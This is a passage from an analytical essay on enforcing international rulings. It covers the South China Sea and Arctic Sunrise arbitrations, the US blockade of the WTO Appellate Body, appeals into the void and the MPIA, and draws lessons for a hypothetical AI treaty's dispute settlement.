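An opt-out for military activities would do much more damage in an AI treaty, because a state could have its army run a data centre and then argue that no tribunal had jurisdiction over it.

The tribunal ruled unanimously on 12 July 2016, 1,267 days after the Philippines started the case. It upheld most of the 15 Philippine claims. It found that China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea had no legal basis, and that China had violated Philippine rights by building on Mischief Reef and obstructing fishing. It did not decide who owns the islands.

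The award bound both countries immediately, with no appeal and no vote by other governments. China declared it null and void and still rejects it. Default appointment kept China from blocking the tribunal's formation but could not make it comply with the award.

### The Arctic Sunrise

In September 2013 Greenpeace activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces seized their ship, the Dutch-flagged *Arctic Sunrise*, and detained all 30 people on board. The Netherlands started an arbitration on 4 October. Russia did not take part or appoint an arbitrator, so the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg appointed the remaining arbitrators.

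In the Arctic Sunrise arbitration, Russia argued that it had excluded disputes about law enforcement when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1997. The arbitrators rejected this argument because the convention allows that exclusion only for fishing and marine research. An AI treaty could likewise limit opt-outs to a short, closed list, so that a state could not write a wider one for itself.

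In November 2013 the Hamburg tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the detainees once the Netherlands posted a bond of 3.6 million euros. Russia did not accept the order, but in December its parliament passed an amnesty that let the activists go home, and the ship was free to leave by the following summer. Russia treated both as its own decisions, so it's hard to tell how much the order contributed.

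The arbitrators ruled against Russia in 2015 and awarded the Netherlands about 5.4 million euros plus interest in 2017. In May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia would pay 2.7 million euros, about half the award. Russia had never taken part in the case, but it still paid something once the amount was small and several years had passed.

### What an ignored award is worth

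Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, told the UN General Assembly in 2020 that the award against China was "now part of international law, beyond compromise". The next year he called it a piece of paper that he would throw in the wastebasket.

Events at sea support the wastebasket view. China has kept its military base on Mischief Reef and still obstructs Philippine boats at Scarborough Shoal. In August 2025 a Chinese warship collided with a Chinese coast guard vessel there while both were chasing a Philippine ship, and the next month China declared a nature reserve at the shoal. The Philippines made a code of conduct with China a goal of its 2026 chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It is therefore negotiating again over behaviour on which it already has a ruling.

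Defenders of the award point to how other governments have used it. Indonesia cited it against China's claims in a note to the UN in 2020. The United States, which has never joined the convention, aligned its position on the South China Sea with the award that year, and India called on the parties to respect it in 2023. In 2024 the Philippines wrote the award into its own law on maritime zones. China also remains a party to the convention, although it could have left with a year's notice and then been protected from new cases.

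The South China Sea award seems to have changed other countries' legal positions much more than China's conduct, perhaps partly because complying would require China to give up a base. Russia, by contrast, could settle the *Arctic Sunrise* case for a relatively small sum. Large states do sometimes accept substantial losses under Annex VII. In 2014 a tribunal gave Bangladesh about three-quarters of a disputed area in the Bay of Bengal, and India accepted the result. But India had taken part in that case, and it gained a settled boundary.

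In an AI dispute, the effect of an award would depend largely on whether B needs anything from the governments that accept it. If B imports its chips, the exporting countries could cite the award as a reason to stop selling to it. If B makes its own chips, it could probably carry on despite the award, as China has.

### Secrecy

Arbitrating an AI violation could expose chip designs, model weights or the intelligence methods used to find a data centre. Arbitration protects these secrets better than the ICJ in one respect, because the parties can agree to closed hearings and a redacted award, while ICJ hearings are normally public. Article IX of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly requires that sensitive information in reports to the Executive Council be kept as confidential as possible.

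Closed hearings do not help if a state refuses to hand over the evidence. The law of the sea convention lets a state withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Under the same rule, B could withhold its training logs.

China boycotted the South China Sea arbitration. Without Chinese documents, the tribunal appointed its own experts and used satellite images and old naval surveys to work out what the reefs had looked like before China built on them. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. If the accused state boycotted an AI case, the arbitrators would need records that the treaty agency's inspectors had already collected.

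A tribunal could also let one expert examine the secret material and report only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run had exceeded 10²⁴ operations, so that the arbitrators never saw the code. Both sides would have to trust the expert, so choosing one would matter as much as choosing the judges. The Indus Waters Treaty offers a precedent for a technical appointment by reserving a seat on its court for an engineer. If India and Pakistan cannot agree on one, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the head of Imperial College London may choose.

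### Speed

The award against China took three and a half years, and appointing the arbitrators took 92 days. Both are far too long for a dispute over a training run that lasts three days. The law of the sea convention partly solves this by letting the standing tribunal in Hamburg issue interim orders while the arbitrators are still being chosen. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case, the tribunal issued its order 32 days after the Dutch request. In 2019 it took 39 days to order Russia to release three Ukrainian naval vessels and their crews. Russia returned the sailors that September in a prisoner exchange and the ships in November.

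Arbitration outside diplomacy can be much faster. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator for a business dispute within 24 hours, and the arbitrator then has five days to decide. At the Olympic Games, arbitrators normally rule on athletes' cases within 24 hours. They can do this because they are already at the Games and the questions are usually narrow, such as whether someone may compete the next day.

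An AI treaty could keep arbitrators on call in the same way and ask them only whether a run should pause. Stopping a three-day run would still require A to discover it almost immediately and B to obey. Bayer would give urgent cases to a rapid-response body of officials and experts that could meet within hours. That might be faster than arbitration, but the body would not be a court.

The rapid-response body could order a pause, and arbitrators could review it afterwards. If the accusation turned out to be false, the arbitrators could order A to compensate B for the lost computing time.

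## How the United States stopped the WTO Appellate Body

Unlike arbitrators, the judges of a standing court are already in office when a case begins, but someone has to choose their successors when their terms end. At the WTO, any single government can block that choice. The United States has done so since 2017, and by December 2019 the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, had too few members left to hear a case.

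### From complaint to retaliation

The rules for WTO cases are in the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which every state accepts when it joins. All the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), supervise each case.

| Stage | What happens | Can one member stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle, normally for up to 60 days | No |
| Panel | The DSB sets up a panel, usually of three trade experts, to rule on the facts and the law | Only at the first meeting that considers the request |
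| Appeal | Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law | No |
| Adoption | The DSB adopts the ruling, which then binds both sides | No |
| Retaliation | If the loser does not comply, the DSB authorises the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods or suspend other trade benefits | No |

A single member can't block the later stages because the DSB decides them by negative consensus. A respondent also can't block a panel by refusing to agree on its members. If the two sides have not chosen the panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them.

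The losing government normally gets a reasonable period to change the offending law, and it owes nothing for past harm. At the WTO, "compensation" means better trade terms for the winner rather than money, according to Hart and Murrill's study for the US Congress, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (2021). If the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner may retaliate. A small country's tariffs may not hurt a great power much, but the great power can't veto them, whereas it could veto the enforcement of an ICJ judgment.

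### The rule that still allows a veto

Until 1995 the trading system worked under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which let any single government, including the accused one, block a panel or its ruling. The *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), states that other governments had often frustrated American claims by delaying cases and blocking rulings. Congress made a faster and more effective system for settling disputes one of its main goals for the negotiations that created the WTO.

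The negotiators made the creation of panels and the adoption of their rulings nearly automatic. Because a losing state could no longer reject a bad ruling, the negotiators added the Appellate Body to correct panels' mistakes. Canada expected governments to appeal only in the rare cases when a panel had made a fundamental error, but they appealed more than 60 per cent of panel reports.

The negotiators left the appointment of appeal judges under the old consensus rule. Article 17.2 of the Understanding requires the DSB to appoint each judge for four years, allows one reappointment, and requires the DSB to fill vacancies as they arise. Under Article 2.4, the DSB decides by consensus. The articles on panels, adoption of reports and retaliation reverse this rule, but Article 17.2 does not, so any WTO member can block an appointment. Pan (2025) reports in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members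 of the WTO Appellate Body* that the legal scholar Geraldo Vidigal concluded from the negotiating records that the negotiators may simply not have noticed this danger.

The DSB's meeting of 24 November 2026 illustrates both voting rules. Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs, and the United States objected. The objection only delays the case, because if Brazil asks again at a later meeting, negative consensus applies and the United States cannot stop the panel. Colombia then proposed, on behalf of 132 members, that the DSB start choosing new Appellate Body members. The United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It can block the proposal in this way at every meeting.

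The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members must hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, so a government that blocks every appointment and reappointment can empty the body within four years of the last one to succeed. The end dates of terms are public, so anyone can predict when too few members will remain to hear appeals.

### Emptying seven seats

Under President Barack Obama, the United States began by opposing individual judges and candidates. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American it had nominated. In 2014 it opposed Kenya's candidate, James Gathii. In May 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, complaining of "abstract discussions" in rulings he had helped to write. All living former members of the Appellate Body protested in a letter that a government's disagreement with a decision does not prove the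 judges exceeded their mandate.

The DSB filled Chang's seat later that year, so the Appellate Body kept working. But its members now had reason to think that a second term might depend on whether the US government liked their rulings.

In 2017, under President Donald Trump, the United States and the European Union disagreed over whether to fill two vacancies together. The United States had previously objected to particular people, but it then refused to let the DSB start any selection, and the seats emptied one after another.

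| Date | Who left | Why | Members remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández (Mexico) | Second term ended | 6 |
| 1 August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim (South Korea) | Resigned to become trade minister | 5 |
| 11 December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche (Belgium) | Second term ended | 4 |
| 30 September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing (Mauritius) | The United States blocked a second term | 3 |
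| 10 December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia (India) and Thomas Graham (United States) | Second terms ended | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | Hong Zhao (China) | First term ended | 0 |

For more than 14 months, the last three members had to hear every new appeal together. After 10 December 2019 only Zhao remained, and one member cannot hear an appeal, so a losing government can block a panel's ruling by appealing "into the void". Zhao, who had joined in the last round of appointments in late 2016, left in late 2020.

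President Joe Biden kept the block and linked it to talks on reform, and Trump has continued it in his second term. In September 2025, the United States refused for the 90th time to lift the block, and its delegates said the country would advance its interests while preserving its sovereignty, Kanth (2025) reported in *WTO* for the Third World Network.

The joint proposal to start appointments had 23 sponsors in November 2017 and now has 132, more than three-quarters of the membership. The sponsors argue that members have a duty to fill vacancies whatever happens in the reform talks. American delegates reply that they have identified 56 cases between 2000 and 2019 in which the Appellate Body departed from the agreements, and that it cannot simply resume work while members discuss how to reform it.

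### The complaints about procedure

USTR published its report two months after the Appellate Body lost its quorum. The report collects objections that American officials had made for about 20 years, under administrations of both parties. Some of the objections are much stronger than others.

The complaint about missed deadlines is the easiest to verify. The Understanding gives the Appellate Body 60 days to decide an appeal, and 90 at most. In its first 15 years it decided 87 of 101 appeals on time and obtained the parties' consent to overrun in the other 14. In 2011, in a case about Chinese tyres, it took 104 days without asking for the parties' consent. Later appeals took 133 days on average, excluding the very large disputes over Airbus and Boeing, and USTR found none after May 2014 that met the deadline. Delay helps the losing country, which can keep an illegal tariff until the case ends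 and owes nothing for the harm caused before then.

The Appellate Body blamed the delays on complicated cases and a shortage of staff. American delegates acknowledged its heavy workload, and Hart and Murrill suspect that they objected more to the lack of consultation than to the extra weeks. The United States had won the tyre case, so it was not complaining just because it had lost. Other members, including Japan, Australia and Chile, raised similar concerns.

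USTR also objects to members who kept working after their terms had ended. Rule 15, a procedural rule that the Appellate Body had written, let them finish appeals they had already started. Some stayed on for more than a year, receiving a monthly payment and a daily fee. USTR considers this a conflict of interest because they were paid until the case ended. It also argues that only the DSB can decide who sits on the Appellate Body.

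Defenders of Rule 15 reply that the Understanding lets the Appellate Body write its own procedures, and that without the rule a new member might have to restart a half-finished appeal. Other courts, including the ICJ, also let departing judges finish their cases, though the ICJ's Statute expressly allows this and the Understanding does not. In a 2017 note, the Appellate Body claimed that nobody had questioned the rule in any appeal until recently. USTR points out that India objected to it in the DSB in 1996, when it was new. The American position is fairly strong on the text, but the blockade made the practice much harder to give up, because no replacements arrived and a departing member's unfinished cases went to an ever smaller group.

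The Understanding limits appeals to questions of law, but USTR accuses the Appellate Body of re-examining facts. In 1998 the Appellate Body would overturn a panel's view of the facts only for an "egregious error" that called the panel's good faith into question. Later it also asked whether the panel had given a reasoned and adequate explanation, a test that a panel can fail much more easily.

The argument is harder when the fact in question is the meaning of a country's own law. In a 2002 case about trademarks that Cuba had confiscated, the Appellate Body interpreted the American statute for itself, though it mostly agreed with the panel. USTR thinks only the panel could do this. But judges can hardly decide whether a statute breaks a treaty without deciding what the statute means, and national courts of appeal also have trouble separating questions of fact from questions of law. Hart and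 Murrill found that the Appellate Body treated the issue inconsistently, which may suggest error more than a plan to gain power.

The United States also objects to passages in Appellate Body reports that were not needed to decide the case. USTR calls these advisory opinions, although nobody had requested them in the way that a UN body requests an advisory opinion from the ICJ. In a 2016 case, Panama accused Argentina of discriminating against its financial services. The Appellate Body decided that the panel had wrongly found the two countries' services comparable, which left no finding of discrimination to uphold. It still interpreted the discrimination rules. The Understanding tells it to address every issue that the parties raise, and Panama had raised this one. USTR replies that judges can address an issue by explaining why they needn't decide it.

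### Zeroing and precedent

The rulings on anti-dumping duties cost the United States more money than the procedural practices it complained about, which cost it little. A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than at home, and the importing country may then impose an extra duty if this harms its own industry. The dispute was over zeroing, a method used to calculate these duties.

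Suppose a foreign company charges $100 for a pump at home. It exports one to the United States for $80 and another for $120. The average export price is $100, so there is no dumping. With zeroing, the American authorities count the first pump as dumped by $20 and enter zero for the second instead of minus $20. The total is then $20 of dumping on exports worth $200, so the duty is 10 per cent.

The Appellate Body first rejected zeroing in 2001, in a case against the European Union over Indian bed linen, and then repeatedly in cases against the United States. It relied on the Anti-Dumping Agreement, which requires a "fair comparison" of prices and, for calculations based on averages, the inclusion of "all comparable export transactions". The United States answered that the agreement never forbids zeroing. It also cited Article 17.6(ii), under which panels must accept a national authority's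 decision if it rests on one of several permissible readings of the agreement.

A dispute over Canadian softwood lumber shows why neither side would concede. In 2004 the United States lost a ruling on its use of zeroing when comparing average prices. It then recalculated the duties by comparing individual sales, still with zeroing. A panel accepted the new method because the rule on individual sales doesn't contain the phrase about all comparable transactions. The Appellate Body reversed that decision in 2006, partly on the ground that it would be illogical for the two methods to give systematically different results. The 2004 ruling follows quite naturally from the text, but the 2006 ruling relied more on the judges' view of the agreement's purpose, and it seems at least arguable that the opposite reading was also permissible.

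Some panels kept siding with the United States. In 2008, in a zeroing case about Mexican steel, the Appellate Body said that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. USTR objects that this made the Appellate Body's rulings binding precedent, although the WTO treaty reserves authoritative interpretations for the members. A government could then be bound by a case it took no part in.

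Charnovitz (2019), in *The Myth of No WTO Precedent*, dismisses this objection as part of a "false narrative". International courts have no formal rule of precedent, but they usually follow their earlier decisions, and the Understanding lists predictability as an aim. Some commentators think the phrase "cogent reasons" only restated this habit. That may be right as law, but in practice the phrase left a panel that disagreed about zeroing with little prospect of changing the outcome.

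USTR has a similar grievance about Chinese subsidies. The subsidy rules cover support that a "public body" gives to other firms. In 2011 the Appellate Body held that a state-owned company counts as a public body only if it has or exercises governmental authority. USTR thinks government control should be enough. It argues that the narrower test lets state-owned companies in China pass on subsidies that other countries cannot counter.

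### The Walker principles

Other members tried to meet these complaints before the Appellate Body ran out of judges. In November 2018 the European Union, China, Canada, India and eight others circulated reform proposals in *Communication from the European Union, China, Canada, India* (WTO, 2018). The United States showed no interest. The General Council, which runs the WTO between its conferences of ministers, then asked New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, to look for common ground. His *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body* (2019), presented that October, contained a draft decision that adopted much of the American position.

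| American complaint | Walker's draft |
| --- | --- |
| Late rulings | The Appellate Body must finish within 90 days unless the parties agree to more time |
| Members serving past their terms | They take no new case in their last 60 days, and finish an old one only if its hearing took place before their term ended |
| Review of facts | The meaning of a country's own law is a fact, so nobody can appeal on it |
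| Unnecessary rulings | The judges address an issue only as far as the dispute requires, and never one that neither side raised |
| Precedent | Rulings create no precedent, and panels take earlier ones into account where relevant |
| Anti-dumping | Judges must apply Article 17.6(ii), the rule on permissible readings |

The draft would also have started the search for a successor automatically, 180 days before an Appellate Body member's term ended. The European Union's ambassador welcomed the draft as sound and balanced (Aguiar Machado, 2019, *EU Statement by Ambassador João Aguiar Machado at the General Council meeting*).

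In their reply to Walker, also titled *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body* (2019), American delegates argued that the existing rules were already clear and that the judges had ignored them. They thought new wording would not help while other members tolerated or even encouraged this. On 9 December, the day before the Appellate Body lost its quorum, the United States opposed the draft in the General Council. The European Union complained that the United States had not offered "any single proposal or counterproposal of its own", according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. opposes Appellate Body decision at WTO General Council*.

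The American objection has some merit. Much of the draft repeats existing rules, and it sets no penalty for judges who break them again. Its only new check is a meeting between members and the Appellate Body at least once a year. But Walker told members that adopting the draft would amount to a shared assessment that the Appellate Body had not always worked as intended, which is close to the admission the Americans had demanded.

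Walker's draft also left the veto in place. Each selection process would have started automatically, but the selection itself was to "follow past practice", which means consensus. The United States could have accepted the text, given up very little, and still blocked every candidate.

### A court that ruled against it, or its only lever

Many trade lawyers and governments think the United States disabled the Appellate Body because it kept losing cases there. By USTR's count, other members had brought 155 disputes against the United States by early 2020, over a quarter of the total, and no other member had faced as many as 100. Up to 90 per cent of the disputes they pursued ended in a finding against an American measure. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a rebuttal written for reporters, concludes that USTR mainly wanted tribunals to leave the administration's protectionist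 measures alone. *Lights Go Out at the WTOs Appellate Body* (2019), from South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes the Appellate Body as a hostage Washington took to increase its leverage.

The United States' losing record is weaker evidence than it seems, because complaining governments choose cases they expect to win and usually do win at the WTO, whoever the respondent is. The United States had itself brought 124 disputes by July 2021, more than any other member. The introduction to USTR's report is better evidence. It denies that the nation can legitimately submit to "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" without American consent. Faster appeals and shorter rulings would not answer that objection, which applies to almost any international court.

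The American defence is that nothing else would have worked. Under negative consensus, the United States could not block the adoption of a ruling it thought wrong. It needed the support of three-quarters of the members to override the judges' interpretation, and many members were content with the rulings. Amending the Understanding requires consensus. American delegates had objected in the DSB for years, including in cases they won, but the judges continued the practices they objected to. Serious reform proposals came only after the seats began to empty. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative, also complained that members were using lawsuits to gain what they could not get in negotiations (quoted in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, 2020).

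In the Americans' favour, Vidigal argues that the consensus rule was plausibly meant to keep anyone whom a member finds unacceptable off the Appellate Body. That would cover the refusal to reappoint Chang, whatever one thinks of the reason. It fits the later blockade much less well, because since 2017 the United States has objected before there were any candidates.

The idea that the United States was applying pressure to win reform explains events up to December 2019 better than it explains what followed. A government seeking reform would normally name the terms on which it will stop applying pressure. The United States turned down a draft that conceded most of its complaints, and it has kept blocking appointments for years after the last of the judges it complained about left. In December 2020, when the Appellate Body had no members left, the US ambassador, Dennis Shea, told the DSB that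 the previous three years had shown that "the Appellate Body thinks it did no wrong", according to *Some Comments on the Trump Administration's Final Statement to the DSB* (2020). The complaints were often sincere and sometimes correct, but the United States seems to have wanted a weaker court than the one it had agreed to, or perhaps no court at all.

### Why the other members did not vote

The members may have been able to get round the veto by voting. Under Article IX:1 of the agreement that founded the WTO, members try to decide by consensus, but if they can't, the General Council and the Ministerial Conference can decide by a majority of the votes cast. Pieter Jan Kuijper, a professor of international law, proposed in November 2017 that the General Council appoint the judges this way. Hillman, whose second term the United States had declined to support, endorsed the idea as legal a year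 later, though she called it an "ugly" fix.

Pan's article sets out the legal argument. Majority voting applies unless the founding agreement or one of the attached trade agreements provides otherwise. The Understanding, one of the attached agreements, requires the DSB to decide by consensus. The General Council has the same members as the DSB, and a footnote to Article IX confirms that it must follow the consensus rule when it meets as the DSB.

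Supporters of a vote answer that the footnote covers only meetings of the DSB. The trade lawyer Henry Gao argues that the consensus rule does not apply when the General Council meets under its own name rather than as the DSB. Kuijper and Gao also rely on Article XVI:3, which gives the founding agreement priority if it conflicts with an attached one. Hillman suggests that an appointment is not a "decision" in the sense of the consensus rule. Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann, another trade lawyer, argues that the United States is breaking its duty to fill vacancies and that this entitles the other members to act.

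Vidigal rejects all of this. The founding agreement requires members to respect special voting rules, so in his view there is no conflict for Article XVI:3 to resolve. He argues that an appointment must be a decision, because the Understanding has no other procedure for appointing anyone. On the American breach, he cites a 1950 ICJ opinion. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had refused to name their members of the commissions for settling disputes under their peace treaties. The treaties let the UN Secretary-General choose a third member if the two sides could not agree on one. The Court advised that he could not do so while one side had named nobody, even if its refusal was unlawful, because one state's breach did not allow others to form a commission in a way the treaty had not provided for.

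Pan prefers a different ICJ opinion from the same year. The League of Nations had supervised South Africa's rule over South-West Africa, now Namibia, before the League ceased to exist. The Court advised that the UN General Assembly could take over the supervision, though no text clearly gave it that task. Pan argues that members should likewise read the WTO's founding treaty so as to keep the organisation working. He proposes that the General Council appoint fewer than seven judges, to show that it is acting in an emergency and not permanently replacing consensus.

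I think most readers of the two provisions would conclude that Vidigal has the stronger argument about the wording, while Pan considers how far the members may depart from it to save the institution.

No judge has considered the question, and Pan notes the irony that the most likely place to challenge the new appointments would be the restored Appellate Body itself.

Members had a chance to test the idea of a majority vote in December 2019, but nobody called one. Charnovitz (2019) pointed out at the time, in *The Attack on the Appellate Body*, that Walker's text was drafted as a decision under Article IX:1, which allows majority votes.

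Legal doubt was only part of the reason. WTO members have avoided voting since 1995, when they held a postal ballot on Ecuador's accession and some waivers, and Gao writes of a "collective phobia of voting". Small countries value consensus because it gives them the same veto as the United States, and they could lose that veto if voting became normal. Some members also wanted to reform the Appellate Body, and feared that reform would stall once it was working again.

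The hardest problem with a vote was that the United States could still have refused to recognise the new judges. It is the largest contributor to the WTO's budget, which members may adopt by a two-thirds majority but in practice adopt by consensus. A US boycott would also have deprived the Appellate Body of much of its purpose, because the United States had been the complainant or the respondent in about 280 of the roughly 600 disputes brought by mid-2021.

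The joint proposal now has enough sponsors to settle the legal argument themselves, because Article IX:2 lets three-quarters of the members adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty. Sponsoring a proposal that the United States will certainly block carries almost no risk for a government, but voting to override the United States could bring retaliation, and it is unclear how many of the 132 sponsors would do so.

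## Trade disputes since the Appellate Body stopped

By blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, the United States gave every WTO member back the veto over rulings that governments had under the old GATT. The United States and several other members have used it.

### How an appeal into the void works

The DSB has 60 days to adopt a panel's ruling, which binds nobody until then. If either side appeals during that time, the DSB must wait until the appeal is over. Since December 2019 a losing government has been able to exploit this rule as follows:

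1. The panel sends its ruling to all members.
2. The loser files a notice of appeal before the DSB adopts the ruling.
3. The DSB may not adopt the ruling until the Appellate Body has finished the appeal.
4. The Appellate Body cannot sit, so the appeal never ends.
5. The loser gets no deadline for changing its law, and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

The losing state doesn't need a good argument for its appeal, because no judge will read it. While the appeal is pending, the ruling can't come up for adoption, so the negative consensus rule doesn't help the winner.

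### The American steel and aluminium tariffs

In March 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. He relied on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Nine WTO members complained. The European Union, Canada and Mexico later made separate deals with the United States, but China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye continued their cases, and all four won on 9 December 2022.

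The tariffs clearly exceeded the ceilings the United States had agreed to, so the cases depended on whether an exception applied. Article XXI(b) of GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in listed circumstances such as war or another "emergency in international relations". Because the article includes the word "considers", which the treaty in the Nicaragua case lacked, American lawyers concluded that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies.

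The panels disagreed, saying that a member has wide discretion over what its security requires but that a panel can check whether there was a war or an emergency. They found neither, and recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with GATT, as Third World Network reported.

USTR (2022) rejected the rulings the same day, arguing that the WTO cannot second-guess a member's response to a security threat. The United States appealed on 26 January 2023, 48 days after the rulings. In its two-paragraph notice in Türkiye's case, it called national security a political matter (WTO, *United States*, 2023). The day after the appeal, American delegates blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 62nd time (Kanth, *China calls US “unilateral bully, rule breaker & supply chain disruptor”*, 2023).

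At that meeting the United States argued that the four countries could instead bring a non-violation complaint, which seeks compensation for lost trade without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. A government might reasonably prefer paying compensation to letting three trade experts judge its security policy. But such a complaint would do little for the four countries, because the United States could also block a ruling on compensation by appealing it to the defunct Appellate Body.

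A working Appellate Body should have decided the appeal by late April 2023, and the DSB would have adopted the result within another month. Losing governments normally get up to 15 months to comply, so the four winners could have asked to retaliate from about August 2024. Instead, the appeal put the cases on hold indefinitely, as the law firm Wiley noted in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. In June 2025 Trump raised both tariffs to 50 per cent for most countries.

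The blockade has also kept the United States from enforcing a ruling it won. China had answered the 2018 US tariffs with tariffs of its own, and in August 2023 a panel ruled that China's tariffs were illegal. *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that China would appeal into the void, and China did so in September. Each country therefore holds a ruling against the other that it cannot enforce. The United States, once the most frequent complainant, seems to have filed no WTO cases between July 2019 and the end of 2025.

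### Indonesia's nickel and other appeals

Indonesia also blocked a ruling by appealing it to the empty Appellate Body. It had banned exports of nickel ore, a raw material for stainless steel and batteries, and required mining companies to process the ore inside the country. The European Union complained in November 2019. A panel ruled for the EU on 30 November 2022, and Indonesia appealed on 8 December, a day before the WTO published the steel rulings. The ban stayed in place while foreign companies, many of them Chinese, built smelters in Indonesia, which was the purpose of the policy. Indonesia is not a great power and had no part in emptying the Appellate Body, but it could stop the case as easily as the United States could.

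Losing governments don't always appeal into the void. In *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, Pahis (2024) sorts the cases of 2020 to 2022 into appeals into the void, appeals to arbitration, and cases in which nobody appealed. Panels circulated nine reports in 2022, according to the WTO's *Dispute settlement* (2023). Six were appealed into the void: the nickel report, the four on steel and aluminium, and one on American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The DSB adopted the other three, which concerned avocados, European steel safeguards and American tariffs on washing machines. The United States had lost much of the washing machine case but did not appeal.

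The European Union has also appealed into the void, after criticising other governments for doing so. In November 2025 it appealed a ruling on its duties on Indonesian steel, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* (2025).

The United States appealed again in February 2026, this time over the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidises clean energy. China had complained about extra tax credits for projects that use American materials, and on 30 January a panel found that they broke three WTO agreements. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States also blocked the 95th proposal to fill the Appellate Body that month.

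The threat of such an appeal may also affect bargaining after a ruling. In China's case against Türkiye over restrictions on electric vehicles, the panel reported on 28 July 2026. The two governments have since asked the DSB to postpone adopting the report while they talk, most recently until 17 December, according to the WTO. If the talks fail, the loser can still appeal into the void unless the two have agreed on arbitration.

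### Complaints and stalled rulings in numbers

Governments have brought far fewer cases since the Appellate Body stopped. The table uses yearly figures from the WTO's *Dispute settlement* (2019) and later WTO totals.

| Period | New disputes per year, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 1995–2009 | 27 |
| 2010–2017 | 17 |
| 2018 | 38 |
| 2019 | 20 |
| 2020–2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 13 |

The number of complaints was falling long before the blockade, and the peak in 2018 was largely due to Trump's tariffs and the reactions to them. The annual average for 2020 to 2024 is less than half the average for 2010 to 2017, which is probably the fairest period for comparison. The pandemic explains some of the drop, at least in 2020, when governments filed only five complaints. Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, think the prospect of an appeal into the void also discouraged governments from suing.

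The total for 2025 comes from the WTO's annual report, as summarised in MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Six of that year's complaints concerned Trump's new tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, so the rise reflects American policy more than renewed confidence in the WTO. The rise may not have lasted. The WTO numbers its disputes in order and had reached 644 by the end of 2025. Brazil's complaint about American tariffs, on which the two countries held talks in September 2026, is number 646, so it was apparently only the second of 2026.

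Ala’i (2026), in *WTO Dispute Settlement*, slides for a panel discussion, counted 31 disputes that were stalled in January 2026 because a government had appealed to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The American appeal that February would make 32, if no government has withdrawn an appeal since. Ala’i also counted 13 disputes in which the two sides had agreed on procedures for appeal by arbitration. The United States has filed more appeals to the defunct body than any other government, but less than half of them. China counted 11 American appeals between December 2019 and January 2023, or 37 per cent of the total.

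### Appeals by arbitration

Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding lets two governments agree to settle a dispute by arbitration. The award binds them without a vote in the Dispute Settlement Body, and if the loser does not comply, the winner can seek permission to retaliate, as in other WTO disputes. Arbitrators can therefore do the Appellate Body's job if both sides agree, but a government that has just lost before a panel has little reason to.

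The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) deals with this by having participating governments agree in advance, as they would in a dispute clause, to use arbitration for appeals against one another as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them. The European Union, China and 17 other members announced it in the WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020).

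Under the procedure Pauwelyn (2023) describes in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, a government that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work just before the report goes to all members. This leaves no official report that either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Three arbitrators hear the appeal instead and normally have 90 days to decide. They address only what they need to resolve the dispute. These limits answer two of the American complaints about the Appellate Body.

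Cambodia's accession in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 WTO members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Participants include Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Mexico. Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear each appeal. The trade figure slightly overstates the MPIA's reach, because it presumably includes participants' trade with outsiders, and the MPIA covers a dispute only if both sides belong.

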